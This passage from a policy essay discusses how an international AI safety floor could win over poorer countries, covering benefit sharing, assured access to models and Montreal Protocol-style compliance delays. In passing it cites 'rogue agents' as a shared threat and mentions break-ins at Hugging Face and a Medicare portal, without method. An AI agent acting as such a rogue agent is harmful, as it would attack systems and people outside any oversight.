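A government in a poorer country could object that the floor protects rich countries at its expense. It can't offer companies Ireland's access to the European market or California's supply of researchers, so light rules may be one of the few advantages it has. The countries with the leading AI companies let those companies grow for years under few domestic rules. The evidence on grey-listing suggests that exclusion would hurt emerging economies most.

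Paying a country with light rules to join could cost far less than the harm, but more countries would then adopt light rules to get the money. The ozone fund avoided this by paying only the cost of complying. A fund for AI could likewise pay for a registry, inspectors and a contact point staffed at night, but not replace lost hosting fees.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe a larger bargain, in which countries that follow safety rules receive a share of AI's benefits. They compare it to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Richer countries could share three kinds of benefit:

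- Resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers.
- Access to finished AI systems, for example at lower prices. Moderate monthly use of one leading model through its paid programming interface cost about $18 when they wrote, which was 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia, measured by GDP per person. Prices have been falling quickly.
- Money, from taxes on AI profits or from companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profit.

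Money is the most flexible incentive, but rich countries have a poor record of providing it. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Computing power and capable models can help criminals as well as doctors, so sharing them may add to the danger that the agreement is meant to reduce. Sharing technology with a country that is behind in the AI race could also encourage it to compete harder by improving its chance of winning.

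The recipients also take a risk. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could use the benefits to force others into policies that don't suit them. It could also break its promise after they had come to rely on its AI, leaving them more dependent than before.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a June 2026 workshop about countries' efforts to control the AI they use. It reports that debates about "AI sovereignty" rarely focus on large-scale threats that countries share, such as cyberattacks or rogue agents. Governments in middle powers and emerging economies worry more about depending on foreign companies and about foreigners profiting from their data. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, people abroad mainly worried that Washington could switch off other countries'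 AI.

The memo considers an offer of "assured access", in which the United States would guarantee a country the use of advanced AI in return for safety commitments. According to the memo, few governments would be likely to trust the guarantee. The bargain also looks most practical for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, which leaves out many of the small countries that might become havens.

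The memo summarises one workshop and continuing research by two American institutions, so it can't show how widespread these opinions are. The workshop took place before the public knew about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and some governments may take the danger more seriously now. But a warning about rogue agents still won't persuade a minister who mainly fears dependence on American companies to give up hosting fees.

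The offer should therefore start with things such a minister already wants that add little danger. Members would warn one another about cyberattacks anyway, and they could also share tools for defending hospitals and banks. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies for any country that asked, which would save a small state the cost of its own technical agency. They also suggest giving countries without advanced AI seats on the organisation's board, so that the countries with the biggest AI companies don't write all the rules.

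Extra time to comply is a riskier concession, because companies could move to whichever country had the latest deadline. The *Montreal Protocol* limited this risk by giving the ten-year delay only to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. A similar rule for AI could give a poorer country several more years to apply the floor to its own small companies, and end the delay if many foreign operators registered there.
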